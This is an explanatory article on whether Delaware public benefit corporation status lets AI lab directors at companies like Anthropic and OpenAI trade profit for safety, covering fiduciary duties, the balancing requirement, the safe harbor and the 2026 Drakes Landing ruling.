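# Does public benefit corporation status let AI lab directors give up profit for safety?

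## What is a public benefit corporation, and which AI labs are one?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding legal document and whose directors must balance that benefit with other considerations, including stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, introduced its PBC law in 2013. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, are both Delaware PBCs. Both sell AI systems and warn that the technology could do serious harm, so their boards may have to choose between releasing a profitable system and delaying it as a precaution. The effect of PBC status on that choice depends on what the law expects of directors in general.

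### Owners, directors and courts

Stockholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors. The board hires and oversees the chief executive, who manages the company. The company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, sets the rules for all of them. It states the company's purpose, its classes of stock and the votes each class gets, and stockholders can amend it. Companies file their charters with the state, where outsiders can get copies. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, for example, draws on documents obtained from the State of Delaware.

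Because directors manage other people's money, they owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, but not to customers or the general public. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for their own gain. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who elect some of its directors, it wrote that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. It concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push a board toward stockholders' financial interests.

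Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is the rule directors should follow, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge later applies to their decisions. The standard of review is usually much easier to meet.

Suppose a board cancels a product after a thorough briefing, the company loses a billion dollars in sales, and a stockholder sues. By default, the judge applies the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors without a conflict of interest. According to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, by the Delaware corporate lawyers Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), a decision stands if the court can attribute it to any rational business purpose. An irrational decision loses the protection because it suggests bad faith. Courts apply stricter tests in some situations, notably when control of a company changes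 hands, but most of the time a director can make a poor decision, even one that looks careless, and still win the case.

### The Delaware form

The PBC came into Delaware law on August 1, 2013, through a new subchapter of the state's general corporation law, *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368). Under section 361, the rest of corporate law still applies to a PBC except where the subchapter adds to or changes it. A PBC therefore has stockholders, a board, a charter and fiduciary duties like any other company.

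Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce one or more public benefits and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". To that end, it must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Section 365(a) places the same obligation, called the balancing requirement, on the board itself.

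The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. The definition also covers the "reduction of negative effects", so making a dangerous technology less dangerous can count as an AI company's public benefit.

A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit, and its heading must state that the company is a PBC. The statute has no test for how specific the benefit must be. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to choose a benefit narrower than the general definition but broad enough to survive a change of business. In their example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should write "nutritious meals" into its charter but leave out how it currently delivers them, so that it need not amend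 the charter whenever the method changes.

The public benefit has no priority over the other interests that a PBC's directors must balance, as Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo point out. On their reading, stockholders could sue the directors for no longer pursuing a return at all, just as they could for abandoning the public benefit. The form may leave directors room to favor safety, but it does not let them ignore profit.

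The remaining obligations are mostly paperwork. A PBC must remind stockholders of its status in every notice of a stockholder meeting. At least once every two years, it must also send them a statement with the objectives the board set for the public benefit, the standards the board chose to measure progress, the facts about its progress, and an assessment of how the company did. The company does not have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

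Financially, a PBC is an ordinary business. It can pay dividends and list its shares on a stock exchange, and it owes tax on its profits. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company listed new state and local tax revenue from the PBC among the reasons for the deal.

A PBC's charter is meant to let directors turn down a high offer for the public's sake without breaching their fiduciary duties. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of the problem (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public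 debate.

### Nonprofits and B Corps

A PBC can be mistaken for two other things, one of which is the nonprofit, or charity. A nonprofit has no owners who can receive its profits, and its directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public it serves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in the case of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Attorney General (2025). No public official represents an ordinary PBC's beneficiaries in this way. Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee that campaigned over OpenAI's reorganization, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that if OpenAI had become a typical PBC with no nonprofit in control, only shareholders could have acted against gross disregard of its mission.

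In Delaware law, "public benefit corporation" always means a for-profit company. In California, the term also refers to a kind of nonprofit, and the California memorandum uses it in both senses on its first page.

The "B Corp" label is the other source of confusion. B Lab, a private organization, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards, whereas PBC status is a legal form that a company adopts through its charter. A company can become a PBC without any outside body examining its public benefit. Delaware does not require certification afterward either, though section 366(c) lets a company write that requirement into its charter or bylaws.

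### The AI labs and their stated benefits

Anthropic has named a public benefit in its charter since at least 2021. Its purpose is now to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers for the company who helped design the trust. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found that the 2021 wording ended with "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In October 2026 the company applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which would make it the most valuable company with PBC status, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

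OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the PBC's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, and Article III of the PBC's charter sets out that mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit's founding document, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

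Neither sentence contains the word "safety". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that this omission will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. He has a point about the wording, but OpenAI also accepted a separate charter provision on safety decisions as a condition of its reorganization. Anthropic's "responsibly" comes closer, but it is loose enough that a board could defend a wide range of conduct under it.

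A bigger difficulty is that both benefits can count in favor of releasing a system. If a new model would speed up medical research, a director could argue in good faith that delaying it would harm humanity. The company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups its work under five goals. One is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Others are that democracies keep the lead in AI and that AI brings unprecedented economic growth, and a board could cite either as a reason to hurry. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that theory, a profitable release may itself serve the public benefit. PBC status makes humanity's interest part of the directors' decision, but they still have to judge what that interest is.

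Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, until it gave up that status. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and is not a Delaware corporation.

### May they, must they, and can anyone make them?

Suppose a lab has finished a new model, and its tests suggest that the model would help criminals break into hospital networks. The engineers need six months to fix the problem. Releasing the model now would bring in two billion dollars over that time. The board is considering waiting.

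The law permits the directors to wait if a stockholder who sued over the lost two billion would lose. Under the safe harbor in section 365(b), a PBC director meets their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it.

If the directors release the model knowing about the hospitals, they break the law only if it required them to wait. The balancing requirement obliges a board to weigh the interests but doesn't fix how much each one weighs, so a director can weigh them and still choose profit.

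Even if the release breached a duty, someone with the right to sue would have to learn of the breach, be willing to bring a case, and persuade a court to delay the release before the damage is done. The statute allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over the balancing requirement.

Companies' own descriptions don't always make clear what the law asks of a public benefit corporation (PBC). When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" a PBC's directors to balance the public benefit with stockholders' interests. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for investors in its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it is "required to balance" them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the law requires directors to weigh these interests but permits a range of results. The requirement does not guarantee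 that safety will sometimes win.

Anthropic conceded in the earlier announcement that PBC status "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". The patients in the hospital example are such stakeholders. They have the most to lose from the release, but they cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement unless they own a good deal of Anthropic stock.

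## Could directors of an ordinary company already give up profit for safety?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, with no public benefit in its charter, could usually hold back a dangerous model too, but they would need a different kind of reason. They must try to increase the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and they may help customers, employees or the public only as a means to that end. Lawyers call this rule stockholder primacy. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) restated it in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* to contrast it with the balancing requirement for public benefit corporations. (Vice chancellors are judges of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important disputes about American companies.) Directors of an ordinary lab must therefore honestly believe that spending on safety will eventually pay for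 itself.

The most famous statement of the rule is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford, who held 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends although it had a surplus of more than $100 million. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he said he hoped to spread the benefits of his industrial system to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued, and the Michigan Supreme Court made the company pay about $19 million in dividends. The court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. The court still let Ford build the plant, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

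The profit does not have to come soon. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, reasoned that stockholders put permanent capital into a company with no planned end, so directors should focus on its long-term value. A lab's directors who give up two billion dollars this year have not broken any duty on that ground alone.

### How a cautious board wins in court

Suppose the lab whose new model would help criminals break into hospital networks is an ordinary company. Its directors wait six months for the fix, and a stockholder sues over the lost sales. The directors can easily answer that the delay may have protected the company from larger losses. If criminals had used the model against hospitals, the company could have faced lawsuits and new regulation and lost business customers, which could have cost it far more than the two billion dollars in lost sales.

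Under the business judgment rule, the judge would not recheck the directors' calculations. The stockholder would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent. Cook describes gross negligence in company law as akin to recklessness. A board that studied the test results, questioned its engineers and recorded its reasons would almost certainly win.

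This defense justifies safety by its benefit to the company. Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider effects on society when they decide what will promote the company's long-term value, because a company that consistently or profoundly harms the wider economy becomes a pariah and cannot make lasting money for its stockholders.

One of the cases Laster discusses shows how much discretion directors have. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell one of its two businesses for roughly $700 a share. Just before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy back its retirees' shares at about $162 each, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the directors. In Laster's view, they could also have left the retirees' shares alone if they believed that employees who saw the company treat retirees well would work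 harder and stay longer. The business judgment rule would have protected either decision.

Directors also have little of their own money at risk. Most large companies' charters contain an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. The law professor John Coffee, whose work Laster discusses, has argued that such clauses would protect disinterested directors who favored the wider economy over their own company's returns, if they could give a credible rationale.

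When the law requires a precaution, the board doesn't need a business reason to take it. Delaware law rejects the argument, once made by some economists, that a company should break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. Laster wrote that this argument would get an F in a class on Delaware corporate law. A director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit breaches the duty of loyalty, however much the stockholders gain.

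This freedom also protects a board that chooses profit. In *McRitchie*, a stockholder sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He alleged that the company put user engagement ahead of safety, citing press reports that its internal research found Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He made the unusual argument that, because most investors own shares in many companies, directors owe a duty to protect the whole economy on which those portfolios depend. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Court dismisses stockholder suit against Meta*, Meta replied that the business judgment rule lets directors consider wider interests but doesn't oblige them to. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. An ordinary board may therefore spend money to avoid harming outsiders,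 but it has no general duty to do so.

### When the business reason runs out

The instrumental defense fails when directors admit that stockholders will never see a return. That happened at craigslist, the classified advertising site, which charged for very few of its listings. eBay owned 28.4 percent of the company, and founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a takeover defense that made it hard for eBay to buy more shares or sell its stake as a block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service even after their deaths.

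In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler struck down the defense. He reviewed it under enhanced scrutiny, a stricter test for takeover defenses and sales of control that requires directors to have acted reasonably. He found no proof that the culture made money for stockholders, and wrote that a for-profit company with other investors was not a proper vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends". He did not order craigslist to charge for its listings, which no one had asked him to do. The two directors lost because they used the company's powers against another stockholder while openly disclaiming profit as the goal.

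An AI lab could get into similar trouble if its directors wrote that they expected no commercial benefit from withholding a model, now or ever, and were doing it for humanity. A lawyer would tell them to find a business reason. They would have one in the hospital case, but might not in others. Laster gives the example of a factory that saves money with a dirtier process, where the owners keep all the savings and the surrounding community bears most of the harm. Releasing a model could work the same way if rival systems had similar abilities and nobody could tell which one a criminal had used. The lab would then bear hardly any of the harm it caused, and its directors could not honestly call withholding the model an investment. If they did so anyway, they would be acting in bad faith, although a stockholder would struggle to prove it.

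The directors' position changes much more when they sell control of the company. The rule for such sales comes from a 1985 takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. To fend off a hostile bid from Pantry Pride, the Revlon board gave stockholders notes, a form of company debt, in exchange for some of their shares. The board then agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 a share, although Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and announced that it would top any Forstmann offer. Forstmann had promised to support the value of the notes, which had fallen, and in return the board accepted terms that effectively ended the bidding.

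The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Revlon* (1986) that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. The court said a board may look after other groups if stockholders benefit, but not once an auction is under way. From then on the directors are "auctioneers" whose job is to get stockholders the best price. This Revlon duty follows from the logic of the instrumental defense. Treating lenders well can help a company that will need to borrow again, but Revlon's stockholders were about to be paid off and would gain nothing from the company's future reputation.

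If the board of an ordinary AI company had decided to sell for cash and had two offers that were equally sure to close, it would have to take the higher one. This would be true even if the higher bidder offered only slightly more and planned to dismiss the safety team, while the other bidder had a strong safety record. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that in this situation "dollars for stockholders" is the only end a board may consider, unless some other law stands in the way.

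Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Musk's bid for Twitter, which shows the same limit. An ordinary board can turn down a bidder, even one who offers far more than the market price. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let a board do so because its directors believed in good faith, after a reasonable investigation, that the company was worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors could not argue this, because their own advisers valued the company at less than Musk was offering. Doubts about Musk as an owner would not have been enough, because the law does not let directors weigh the public's interest for its own sake.

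A conflict of interest also removes the protection of the business judgment rule. At Trados, a translation software company, venture capital funds held preferred stock, which entitled them to be repaid before common stockholders received anything. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Executives received $7.8 million in bonuses, the preferred holders took the rest, and common stockholders got nothing. Most of the directors had ties to the funds or stood to collect a bonus, so Laster, who decided the resulting case in 2013, made them prove that the deal was entirely fair, the strictest test in Delaware. He found that they had barely considered the common stockholders, but ruled for the directors because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

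At a lab, that test could catch a director who voted to delay a model while owning a large stake in a competitor. A strong belief that AI is dangerous should not be enough, because judges look for a personal benefit that other stockholders do not share. A large stake in the lab itself does not count either, because Delaware judges think it gives a director the same interest as other stockholders. That view lends some support to Anthropic's complaint that paying directors in stock tilts boards toward profit.

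### Stout and Strine on whether the rule is real

Scholars disagree about whether stockholder primacy counts as law when boards can satisfy it so easily. The late law professor Lynn Stout argued that it does not in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) and later in her book *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012). She read *Dodge* as a case about a majority owner mistreating minority owners, and its famous sentence about profit as an aside that the judges did not need to reach their result. She pointed out that no Delaware statute tells directors to maximize stockholders' wealth, and that the business judgment rule stops courts from enforcing any such command. She saw *Revlon* as a narrow exception that directors can avoid by not selling the company.

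Strine disagreed in a 2015 article, *The Dangers of Denial*, which Laster quotes at length. Within the limits of their discretion, he wrote, directors must "make stockholder welfare their sole end". He accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending otherwise. He thought this was harmful because people who believe that boards already have a duty to protect workers or the environment may not press for regulation that would protect them. In an earlier article, he found it odd that the public is shocked whenever an energy company cuts corners on environmental protection to make more money.

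Strine and Stout disagree less about outcomes than about which question matters. Strine describes the standard of conduct, and Stout mostly describes the standard of review. Strine has the stronger argument on the standard of conduct, because judges in *Revlon* and *eBay* ruled against directors who had put something else ahead of stockholders, and Delaware judges still recite the rule that stockholders come first. But the cases also support Stout's point that this rule seldom decides the result. No board in any of these cases lost because it had made a product safer. Stockholders won in *Dodge* and *eBay* after controlling owners had used their power against a minority, and in *Revlon* a bidder won after the board had shut it out.

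*McRitchie* has reopened part of the argument. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called it unsurprising that directors have no duty to reduce the harm their companies do to others, but objected that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on their freedom to choose to. Strine's position has also shifted. Since leaving the bench, he has urged directors to use their wide discretion to respect everyone a company affects, provided that they also seek to advance stockholders' interests. He has also called for more companies to become PBCs, which would make little sense if he thought ordinary law already achieved the same thing.

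### The gap a PBC could fill

PBC status makes little difference in everyday business. Ordinary directors can already delay a launch, pay for more testing or refuse a customer, and a PBC board that does these things will seldom need its status to win a lawsuit. The status helps most with a precaution that will never pay for itself. An ordinary board has to justify such a precaution by claiming a future benefit to stockholders that it may not believe in, while PBC directors can record their actual reason. This honesty is useful in litigation because Delaware lets stockholders demand a company's internal records before they sue.

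The gap is wider for sales of control, though Delaware may have narrowed it. In 2025 the state amended section 144 of its corporation law to shield certain transactions from challenge if a majority of disinterested directors, or a committee of them, approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. According to Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, that protection may now cover sales of control at ordinary companies too. It should help a board that ran a sloppy auction. It probably does much less for directors who knowingly took a lower price for the public's sake, since the *Revlon* judges called it disloyal to prefer another group to stockholders.

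A company could restrict how it pursues profit without becoming a PBC. Laster noted that an ordinary charter can limit the company's purpose, and he drafted a sample clause that allows only businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Directors would then have to seek profit within that limit, and a stockholder could ask a court to declare acts outside it void. A lab could in principle write a similar clause against releasing models that fail a named safety test. That would bind its board more tightly than a PBC's duty to balance competing interests, but few investors would likely accept it.

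Ordinary corporate law also doesn't require directors to weigh the public's interest for its own sake. Meta's directors did not have to show that they had considered teenage girls except as users whose welfare might affect the company's value. PBC directors must consider the people their company materially affects, whether or not doing so benefits stockholders.

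## What does Delaware law ask of these directors, and how has a court read it?

The special duties of PBC directors come from section 365 of the Delaware Code. Subsection (a) requires them to balance competing interests, subsection (b) defines when a court must treat their duties as met, and subsection (c) limits the consequences for them if they fail to balance. Companies relied on these rules for thirteen years before a judge interpreted them. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that there was no direct case law on PBCs until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook decided *Drakes Landing*.

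### The duty to balance

Under Section 365(a), the board "shall manage or direct" the business in a way that balances stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit, so balancing is compulsory. The law firm Wachtell Lipton writes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors "can and must" balance these interests.

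The section gives the interests no weights, does not define balancing, and prescribes no method for it. The board of the lab whose new model would help criminals attack hospitals could study the test results, decide that the danger to patients outweighs two billion dollars in sales, and wait. Another board could study the same results, conclude that most hospitals can defend themselves, and release the model. Both boards would have balanced the interests, and a board clearly breaks the rule only if it leaves one of them out.

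"Materially affected" has no definition either. The hospitals' patients would surely qualify, since a break-in could delay their treatment. Customers who need the model for legitimate work might also qualify, since they would go six months without it. A lab with hundreds of millions of users affects so many people in so many ways that their interests can support either decision.

Even so, the phrase requires directors at every lab to weigh safety, whatever public benefit the charter names. Ebrahim complained that OpenAI's stated benefit omits the word "safety", but section 365(a) makes that omission less important. Directors who ignored a serious danger to outsiders would be ignoring people whom the company materially affects, even if its charter promised only cheaper software.

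It is less clear how often a board must balance the three interests. Section 365(a) concerns how the board manages the business, which might let it favor stockholders in one decision and the public in the next. Section 365(b) refers to individual decisions that implicate the balancing requirement, which suggests that each important decision needs its own balancing. Cook did not have to choose between these readings. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advises PBCs, recommends the cautious course of considering all three interests in every material decision and documenting that the board did so.

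### The safe harbor

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people, such as patients, just because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Directors owe the duty to balance, like their other fiduciary duties, to the corporation and its stockholders. This spares companies an unmanageable number of lawsuits, since almost anyone could argue that a large AI lab affects them. It also leaves enforcement to stockholders, who have the most to gain from profit.

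The rest of section 365(b) is the safe harbor for informed and disinterested decisions that are "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This last condition is easy to meet, because it is enough that one sensible person could have approved. Directors who meet the conditions are "deemed to satisfy" their fiduciary duties, even if a judge thinks the board struck a terrible balance.

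Greco and Guarnera describe the safe harbor as a statutory business judgment rule. The two are close, but the judge-made rule also requires good faith, which section 365(b) does not mention. Suppose the lab's directors read every report on the hospital risk, had no personal stake in the outcome, and agreed to give the patients no weight. They were informed and disinterested, and some sensible executives would have approved the release, so the text of section 365(b) might protect them even though they deliberately broke section 365(a). A judge would probably resist that result, perhaps by reasoning that the safe harbor protects only directors who try to balance, even if they do it badly. The problem did not arise in Cook.

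### Stock, conflicts and damages

Under Section 365(c), a PBC director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, except where it would create one at an ordinary company. Without this provision, a stockholder could argue that a director who owns the company's stock has a financial interest in the outcome, and so is never disinterested and can never use the safe harbor.

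The exception could apply to directors like those at Trados who had ties to its preferred stockholders. It would not apply to a lab director who owns fifty million dollars of common stock and votes to release the model. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes the rule as a clarification that Delaware made when it amended section 365 in 2020. The rule also protects cautious directors, but it helps profit-minded ones more, since their stock gives them a reason to vote for release.

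Section 365(c) also limits directors' personal liability. Unless directors have a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or indemnification. This matters because exculpation does not cover bad faith, and indemnification, the company's payment of its directors' legal costs and sometimes of what they owe, depends on good faith. Under the original 2013 law, a company had to write this protection into its charter. Since 2020 it has applied by default unless the charter provides otherwise, as Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, explains.

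If the lab's directors release the model without ever discussing hospitals, they break section 365(a). They should also fall outside the safe harbor, because they did not inform themselves about the people at risk. If the charter has the usual exculpation clause, they still pay no damages, and the company may cover their lawyers' fees. But a court could declare that they had breached their duty, or order them to reconsider, because this part of section 365(c) concerns only exculpation and indemnification.

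Under the exception for charters, a lab could make a stronger promise by providing that a failure to balance counts as bad faith. Its directors would then risk their own money whenever they ignored the public. This would make directors harder to recruit, which is probably why the legislature chose the opposite default.

### How two lenders gained control of MPower

MPower Financing, the company in *Drakes Landing*, lends to international students who want to attend American universities. It had issued more than $600 million in loans by the time of the lawsuit, and in late 2024 it seemed to be on the way to profitability. But MPower funds its loans with borrowed money, and its agreements with its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025. It had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling new shares at more than $20 each, but the attempt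 had failed.

Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, together held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the nine directors. On January 20 the funds offered $15 million in new financing. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price that later rose to $2.25. MPower's last funding round, in July 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the two funds nearly 85 percent of the company and cut the other stockholders' stake from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

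The board approved the proposal the next day but remained free to look for a better one. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors, and even the stockholders who later sued accepted that all three were independent. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. It told Gordian to look for a deal that would raise as much money while diluting the other stockholders much less. Outside investors had nine days in March to study the company's records and make offers.

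The stockholders who sued alleged that the search was poor because Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had recommended a stockholder vote. Phillip Riese, who served on the special committee, had told the board that any dilutive deal should go to a vote. Stockholders with more than half of the shares wrote to the board to object.

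The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote. The final loan came to about $28.1 million. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors, and MPower now needed their consent to issue stock, borrow, merge or hire and fire managers.

Eleven current and former stockholders sued in August 2025, more than four months after the deal. Together they held nearly 30 percent of the common stock, and one of them was Educational Testing Service, the nonprofit that runs the TOEFL English exam. They accused the three committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two funds of aiding the breach. Cook refused to speed the case up. At a hearing in April 2026 the stockholders dropped their request for an order against MPower and the committee, and that July Cook dismissed the remaining claims for good. He ruled on a motion to dismiss, a stage before trial when a judge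 accepts the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they could support a claim.

### No duty to get the best price

The stockholders based their case on the Revlon duty. Neither side appeared to dispute that the deal changed control of MPower, or that the duty would have bound the committee at an ordinary company. They disagreed about whether PBC status changed that.

To answer, Cook had to decide what *Revlon* requires, and Delaware's precedents conflict. The state's Supreme Court has written that *Revlon* creates no new fiduciary duty, but also that there is a single Revlon duty, to get stockholders the best price. Cook distinguished *Revlon* as a standard of conduct, under which directors must maximize the price, from *Revlon* as a standard of review, under which judges apply enhanced scrutiny. Cook held that the standard of conduct does not bind PBC directors, because a director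 cannot focus on price alone while balancing it against other interests.

Leo Strine had reached the same conclusion in a 2014 article, which Cook quotes, calling it one of the statute's most important consequences. Even the MPower stockholders conceded that a court might have to modify the Revlon duty for a PBC. On Cook's reading, a PBC lab with two cash bids could accept the lower one because that bidder had the better safety record, which an ordinary corporation could not do.

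Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers already regarded PBC status as a "sweet pill", a play on the poison pill, a common defense against hostile bidders. They think it lets directors refuse a higher bidder who will not support the company's mission, and may even require them to. Cook's reasoning supports the freedom to refuse but does not establish a duty to, because directors must still weigh stockholders' financial interests and could give them the most weight.

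The firm also cautions that this part of the ruling does not bind later courts, since Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbor and did not rely on his view of *Revlon*. That is correct, but a later judge would find it hard to disagree with him, because Section 365(a) requires directors to balance competing interests and makes no exception for a sale of the company.

### Why the safe harbor protected the committee

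Section 365(b) does not specify who must prove that its conditions hold. Cook put the burden on the plaintiff stockholders, by analogy with a ruling on another Delaware safe harbor. They had to allege facts suggesting that at least one condition was not met. Because they had conceded that the committee members were disinterested and independent, those facts had to suggest that the decision was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved it.

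The statute does not define "informed", so Cook turned to the word's ordinary meaning and to company law, under which directors should learn all the material information reasonably available to them before they decide. The standard of review determines how far short of this they must fall before a court will fault them. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff has to show gross negligence, and the stockholders admitted that they had no facts to show it. Under enhanced scrutiny, it is enough that the directors' efforts fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook thought the stockholders failed both tests, so he did not choose between them.

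The stockholders failed the enhanced scrutiny test because their complaint concerned only money. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests they balance, so plaintiffs who call them uninformed must address all three. The stockholders alleged that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, but they alleged nothing about its attention to students or to MPower's mission.

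The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook answered that plaintiffs cannot add allegations in a brief, and that these plaintiffs had no facts to support this one. When they objected that they had no record of the committee's deliberations, he replied that they could have demanded the company's records before suing and had chosen not to.

Cook's wording leaves unclear whether a plaintiff must show that the directors neglected all three interests or only one of them, which could matter a great deal to an AI lab. Morrison Foerster thinks his reasoning suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered just one. Cook found the complaint about price inadequate partly because price was only one of the three interests, which supports that reading.

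If judges applied the same logic to safety, a stockholder could prove that a board never looked at the hospital risk and still lose because the board had studied its sales forecasts. That would nearly abolish the balancing requirement, so a judge with such a case would have good reason to limit Cook's remark to plaintiffs who never mention balancing. Morrison Foerster itself advises directors to consider all three interests. Meanwhile, a careful plaintiff will try to allege that the board failed on each one.

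The stockholders also failed on the safe harbor's last condition, which denies protection to a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Cook equated such a decision with waste, which Delaware judges define in almost the same words. Waste is very rare, because the company must have received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower received cash it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste, however low the share price. Under Cook's reading, judges have little say over the quality of a decision once they accept that the directors were informed and disinterested.

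Cook added that the committee would almost certainly have won even without the safe harbor, because MPower's exculpation clause and the amended section 144 would have protected it unless it had acted in bad faith. He accepted that a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors had "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. But he noted that section 365(c) seems to rule this out for exculpation when the directors have no conflict.

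The defendants had not relied on section 365(c), so Cook did not decide how it works. It is still unclear whether "conflict of interest" refers only to the directors who made the decision or to anyone on the board. If it refers to anyone on the board, the other directors could lose this protection because of one conflicted colleague, even one who never voted.

The stockholders had argued that one of Tilden Park's two directors had a conflict because the fund had chosen him. Cook rejected that argument because, under Delaware law, a director does not have a conflict merely because a party to the deal picked them. The same principle would help directors chosen by a lab's investors or, at Anthropic, by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

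### The claim against the lenders

The safe harbor also ended the case against Tilden Park and King Street. Section 365(b) deems the directors to have satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to have aided.

Delaware's other protections do not deem directors' duties satisfied. An exculpation clause leaves the breach in place, and in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015) the Delaware Supreme Court held that such a clause does not protect an alleged accomplice. Section 144 bars certain remedies against directors, but a claim against an accomplice may likewise survive it.

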